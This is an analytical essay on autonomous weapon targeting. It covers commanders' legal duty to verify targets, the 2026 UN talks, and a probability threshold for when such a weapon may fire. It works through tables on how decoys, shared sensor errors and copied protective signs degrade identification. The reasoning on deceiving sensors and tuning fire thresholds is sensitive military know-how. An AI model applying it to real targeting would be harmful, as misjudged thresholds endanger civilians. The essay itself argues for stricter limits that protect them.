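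Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that commanders cannot fully meet their duty to verify targets at launch. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and singling out the specific object. A commander can decide beforehand that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but cannot single out a tank that nobody has found yet. Sari concludes that the duty lasts until the specific target has been identified. If so, the commander can't finish weighing the harm to civilians at launch either, because that assessment depends on knowing the target.

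Sari's account fits the facts better, but a machine cannot owe a legal duty. A commander who leaves the last step to software relies on a match he will never see, and that reliance is reasonable only if the match is strong evidence.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, stresses that a target profile is only a stand-in for whatever the military wants to hit. A profile based on weight or heat will also fit some objects that nobody meant to attack. Both the group and the ICRC want states to ban profiles that represent people.

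The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. A weapon could identify the bus correctly but attack it after it had gone back to carrying civilians. The propane tank in Zaporizhzhia posed the same problem. A battle tank doesn't stop being military between launch and impact, although it may belong to an ally or its crew may be surrendering.

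### The United Nations talks in 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. According to the ICRC's working paper, the group's July 2026 draft would ban weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for identification that is adequately predictable and reliable. A draft from the previous December had limited targets to objects that are military by nature, but the July draft did not include that limit.

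The group adopted its final report in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The final text kept a description of the weapons, a requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words would not have set a threshold, but a state required to show that its weapon was reliable would have needed some measure of the weapon's error rate.

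The treaty's parties then held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. It gave the experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, but left open whether that instrument would be binding. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still proposed at about two in the morning on the last night to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes the outcome as a softened agreement without a commitment to binding rules.

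The United States holds that humanitarian law already contains the prohibitions these weapons need. In a 2024 statement, it said that states should spell out how that law applies to autonomous weapons and how armies can carry it out, and pointed to draft articles it had submitted with other countries. According to Jurist, it favoured voluntary norms over new treaty bans at the conference.

Russia also says existing law is enough. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate sees no convincing case for extra restrictions and expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. He accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form. His claim about reduced harm is plausible, since a machine can apply the same evidence threshold to its hundredth target as to its first, while a frightened crew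 may not. But whether this reduces harm depends on where people set the threshold.

Most participating governments replied that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and Austria warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

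All these governments accept that humanitarian law applies. They disagree over whether its general terms are specific enough, and the agreed text has not settled what those terms mean. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. A published evidence threshold would fit either approach, since the United States could treat it as a way to carry out existing law and a treaty could require one.

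### A threshold from two harms

The simplified form of Schmitt and Schauss's inequality supplies the threshold. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the object is a real and lawful target. Let *W* be the harm of a wrongful attack and *M* the harm of missing a real target, which takes the place of the value of a correct strike. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W* and holding fire one of *p* × *M*, so the weapon should fire only if

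*p* ≥ *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, or 99 percent.

How much evidence this takes depends on the base rate. If one object in 100 is a real target, the odds start at 1 to 99. A probability of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. The evidence must therefore multiply the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801, which means that it must be 9,801 times likelier to come from a real target than from anything else. In general,

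evidence needed = (*W* ÷ *M*) × (number of other objects for each real target).

A single sensor will rarely be that good. But suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each give a reading that is 100 times more likely to come from a real target. If their errors are independent, the two readings together are 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more likely to come from a real target. The odds become 10,000 to 99, and the probability is just over 99 percent, so the weapon may fire. If one trick fools both sensors, the second reading adds nothing, so the odds are 100 to 99 and the probability is about 50 percent.

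### How little deception it takes

In practice, an enemy will disguise only some of the objects a weapon sees. Suppose real targets always pass both sensors, and ordinary objects pass each sensor independently 1 time in 100. The table shows what happens as the enemy disguises more of the non-targets to pass both.

| Share of non-targets that always pass both sensors | How many times likelier the evidence is from a real target | Probability of a real target |
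|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 98.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 910 | 90.2% |
| 1 in 100 | about 99 | 50.0% |
| 1 in 10 | about 10 | 9.2% |

The weapon stays above its threshold only if the share is below about one in 490,000. The share of decoys among Russian drones over Ukraine is far higher.

Adding sensors doesn't help if the same trick fools them too. When one non-target in 1,000 can pass every test, a real target is at most 1,000 times as likely to pass as a non-target, however many tests the weapon runs. The weapon can't reach the required ratio of 9,801 without a source of evidence that the trick doesn't affect.

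A designer should therefore ask how two sources could be wrong for the same reason before counting them as two. Two cameras that run the same software are close to one source. The Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 were also close to one source, and any number of reviewers at Minab would have been too if they had all read the same old record. It helps to combine different physical measurements, or records that different people collected for different reasons. But no pair of sources is independent against every trick, because an enemy can try to fool both a camera and a heat sensor.

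### Objections to a number

The scores that recognition software produces are not probabilities, so a designer who tells the weapon to fire at a score of 99 percent has not applied the formula. The weapon needs measured error rates, which take a lot of testing. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show a false positive rate below one in 9,801, they need more than 29,000 error-free trials on non-targets. Showing that each of two sensors errs less than once in 100 takes only about 300 error-free trials per sensor. But combining these results assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and only the long test of both sensors together would show whether they are.

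Enemies also change the error rates. Tests on thirty thousand pictures of ordinary lorries reveal little about how a weapon will classify a lorry that somebody painted last week to deceive it. A force can have a separate team try to deceive the weapon before the enemy does, and rely on the error rates measured against that team. It can also let test results expire, so that a weapon that passed in spring must be tested again before it is used in autumn. Neither measure covers a trick that nobody has thought of. Evidence that only just reaches the threshold in tests will probably fall short in war, so the designer needs a wide margin above the threshold or a narrower task for the weapon.

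A more basic and reasonable objection is that there is no common measure for harms as different as a child's death and a missed supply truck. But any weapon that sometimes fires and sometimes holds fire has a threshold, and the programmer sets it by default if the commander doesn't. A weapon that attacks anything it judges at least 90 percent likely to be a target accepts, at the margin, one wrongful attack for every nine correct ones. Its owners are acting as if a wrongful attack were at most nine times as bad as a missed target, even if they have never discussed it.

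Raising *W* from 99 to 999 times *M* moves the threshold only from 99 to 99.9 percent, but it multiplies the evidence needed by about ten. People who disagree about the ratio can calculate how much evidence each value requires. Sometimes the sensor evidence will fall short of even the lower requirement, and they can then agree that the weapon should not fire without settling the ratio.

The formula can also give answers that are far too permissive. Suppose a missile would kill 100 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew of a friendly jet. If only lives count, the threshold is 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 percent, and a ship could fire at an object that was 98 percent likely to be friendly. The law needs a minimum standard, such as Haque's rule that the evidence for a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. The formula should only raise the requirement above that minimum.

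Lawyers will add that a calculation cannot settle whether an attack is lawful. A court asks what a reasonable commander would have done, and the ICRC insists that humans must make the legal judgement. A commander also has to weigh the harm to people near a real target, which the formula leaves out. An attack that meets the threshold may therefore still be unlawful, but the weapon's owners, by their own valuation, should not want an attack that falls below it.

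### Missiles, vehicles and people

The same formula asks for very different amounts of evidence against different targets. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Possible target | *W* ÷ *M* | Threshold | Other objects for each real target | How many times likelier the evidence must be from a real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship, few aircraft about | 4 | 80% | 1 | 4 |
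| Missile approaching a ship, sky full of friendly jets | 4 | 80% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Tank in open country | 9 | 90% | 9 | 81 |
| Army lorry on a shared road | 99 | 99% | 10 | 990 |
| Fighter near a village | 999 | 99.9% | 100 | 99,900 |

Missiles are the easiest case, because failing to stop one may mean losing a ship and few other things fly like a missile. Sari gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted. It can search, track and fire without an operator. Its usual targets are military by nature, and civilians are mostly absent. However, the evidence needed rises a thousandfold when many friendly jets are flying nearby, as it did around the Patriot batteries and *Gettysburg*. A ship's crew should not assume a weapon is safe on the evening their own aircraft return just because it was safe the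 night before.

When the target is a tank, *W* depends largely on what the weapon might hit instead. It is small if the other objects are decoys and wrecks, because a mistake only wastes a munition, but large if some are allied tanks or buses. A designer should calculate the risk of each kind of mistake separately, because an average over many harmless decoys can hide a serious risk to a few buses.

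No camera or heat sensor can supply evidence that is 990 times more likely if a lorry belongs to the army than if it is a civilian lorry of the same model. The missing evidence has to come from another source, such as the lorry being on a road that civilians cannot use, or a person who has watched it leave a depot.

People are harder still to identify as lawful targets, because a fighter can lose and regain protection through what he does. Even in a trench with no civilians nearby, some soldiers will be wounded or trying to surrender. If they make up one in 20 of the people a weapon detects, and its software can't distinguish them from the rest, the chance that a detected person is a lawful target is at most 95 percent. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

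Human soldiers probably don't reach 99.9 percent in a close fight either, but a soldier who hesitates may die, which makes *M* large. A drone sent out to find targets has no life to defend, so letting a person go usually does much less harm unless that person is about to kill someone. On current evidence, the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons of this kind is sound, although better recognition of surrender could weaken part of the argument for it.

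### Limits of time and place

A commander can reduce the evidence a weapon needs by choosing where it searches. If half the objects in an area are real targets, instead of one in 100, the requirement in the original example falls from 9,801 to 99. One good sensor would then be enough, as it was for the CAPTOR mine in deep water.

The commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Reconnaissance may show that a field contains only enemy vehicles at noon, but refugees may be crossing it by three o'clock. The weapon will keep operating as if only enemy vehicles were there unless someone sets a time after which it must stop. The enemy may also learn where the weapon searches and fill the area with decoys.

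Time limits also matter because mistakes add up. A weapon that wrongly attacks only one non-target in 10,000 will attack two civilian lorries on average if it watches a motorway until 20,000 have passed. A limit on the number of attacks is useful too, especially for a swarm whose members run the same software and so share its mistakes. Somebody should see the result of the first strike before the rest of the swarm attacks.

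### Looking again and holding fire

The formula compares firing with holding fire, but a weapon can often take a second look. Suppose its confidence is exactly at the 99 percent threshold. In 100 such attacks, on average one would be wrong, and it would do as much harm as missing the 99 real targets. A second look that caught half of all mistakes would prevent, on average, harm equal to that of 49.5 missed targets. It would be worthwhile even if 30 of the 99 real targets escaped in the meantime. In general, a weapon at its threshold should look again if the share of mistakes it would catch exceeds the chance of losing a real target.

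At Minab, and in the 1994 shootdown of the Black Hawks over Iraq, even a small chance of catching the mistake would have justified the delay. But when a missile is seconds from impact, taking a second look may mean losing everything the weapon is there to protect.

A high threshold is of little use if the weapon treats missing evidence as evidence of a target. A weapon that holds fire by default needs positive evidence for every attack. It does not attack if a sensor fails, a map is too old or an object resembles nothing in the training data. It also has to record its own faults so that it does not repeat the *Gettysburg* crew's mistake of trusting a failing IFF.

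Under this default, an enemy who can blind one sensor can keep the weapon from firing at all. An army can accept that for a drone hunting lorries, because the result is that some enemy lorries escape. A navy may not be able to accept it for a ship under missile attack, whose weapons might need to treat anything fast and incoming as hostile for a few minutes. If that rule is needed, an officer who knows where the friendly aircraft are should switch it on, and it should switch off automatically.

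### When a sign of protection should stop an attack

A weapon could give a red cross, a white flag or a civilian transponder code more weight than a gun barrel or a military paint scheme. The formula already has this effect wherever a wrongful attack is much worse than a miss, because weak evidence can then be enough to stop an attack but not to permit one. If the odds that an object is a real target are 100 to 1, just above the 99 percent threshold, a sign that is twice as likely on a protected object as on a real target cuts them to 50 to 1, or about 98 percent, and the weapon must hold fire. An equally strong sign of hostility on an object with starting odds of 1 to 99 raises the probability only from 1 to about 2 percent.

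The enemy can exploit this by copying the signs. Suppose that on the road with one ambulance for every 20 army trucks, where 95 percent of the ambulances carry the word "ambulance", the army now paints the word on every truck. A marked vehicle then has about a 95.5 percent chance of being an army truck. That is still below 99 percent, so the weapon should not attack any marked vehicle, and the deception protects all of the army's trucks from it.

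It would be better to pass the marked vehicles to people than to lower the threshold, which would do more harm than good. If the weapon attacked every marked vehicle, it would hit about 21 trucks for every ambulance, and at a harm-to-gain ratio of 99 to 1, the harm to the ambulances would be more than four times the gain. People can follow a marked vehicle to see whether it goes to a hospital or an ammunition dump. They can also give the warning that the law normally requires before an attack on a medical vehicle the enemy is misusing, which a drone without a radio link cannot do.

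Signs that are hard to forge, such as encrypted codes, work for a force's own aircraft, but ambulance crews, reporters and families in cars must rely mostly on paint and cloth. If a force set a weapon to accept only signs that are hard to forge, it would rule out nearly every sign that civilians can make.

Missile defence needs a stricter rule about what may stop it from firing, because one forged signal could leave a ship open to attack. The order to hold fire should come over an authenticated channel, and the radar should keep checking whether the object moves like an aircraft. For a drone hunting lorries, being fooled into holding fire is acceptable much more often, because a lorry that gets away usually does no harm in the next few minutes and the force can look for it again.
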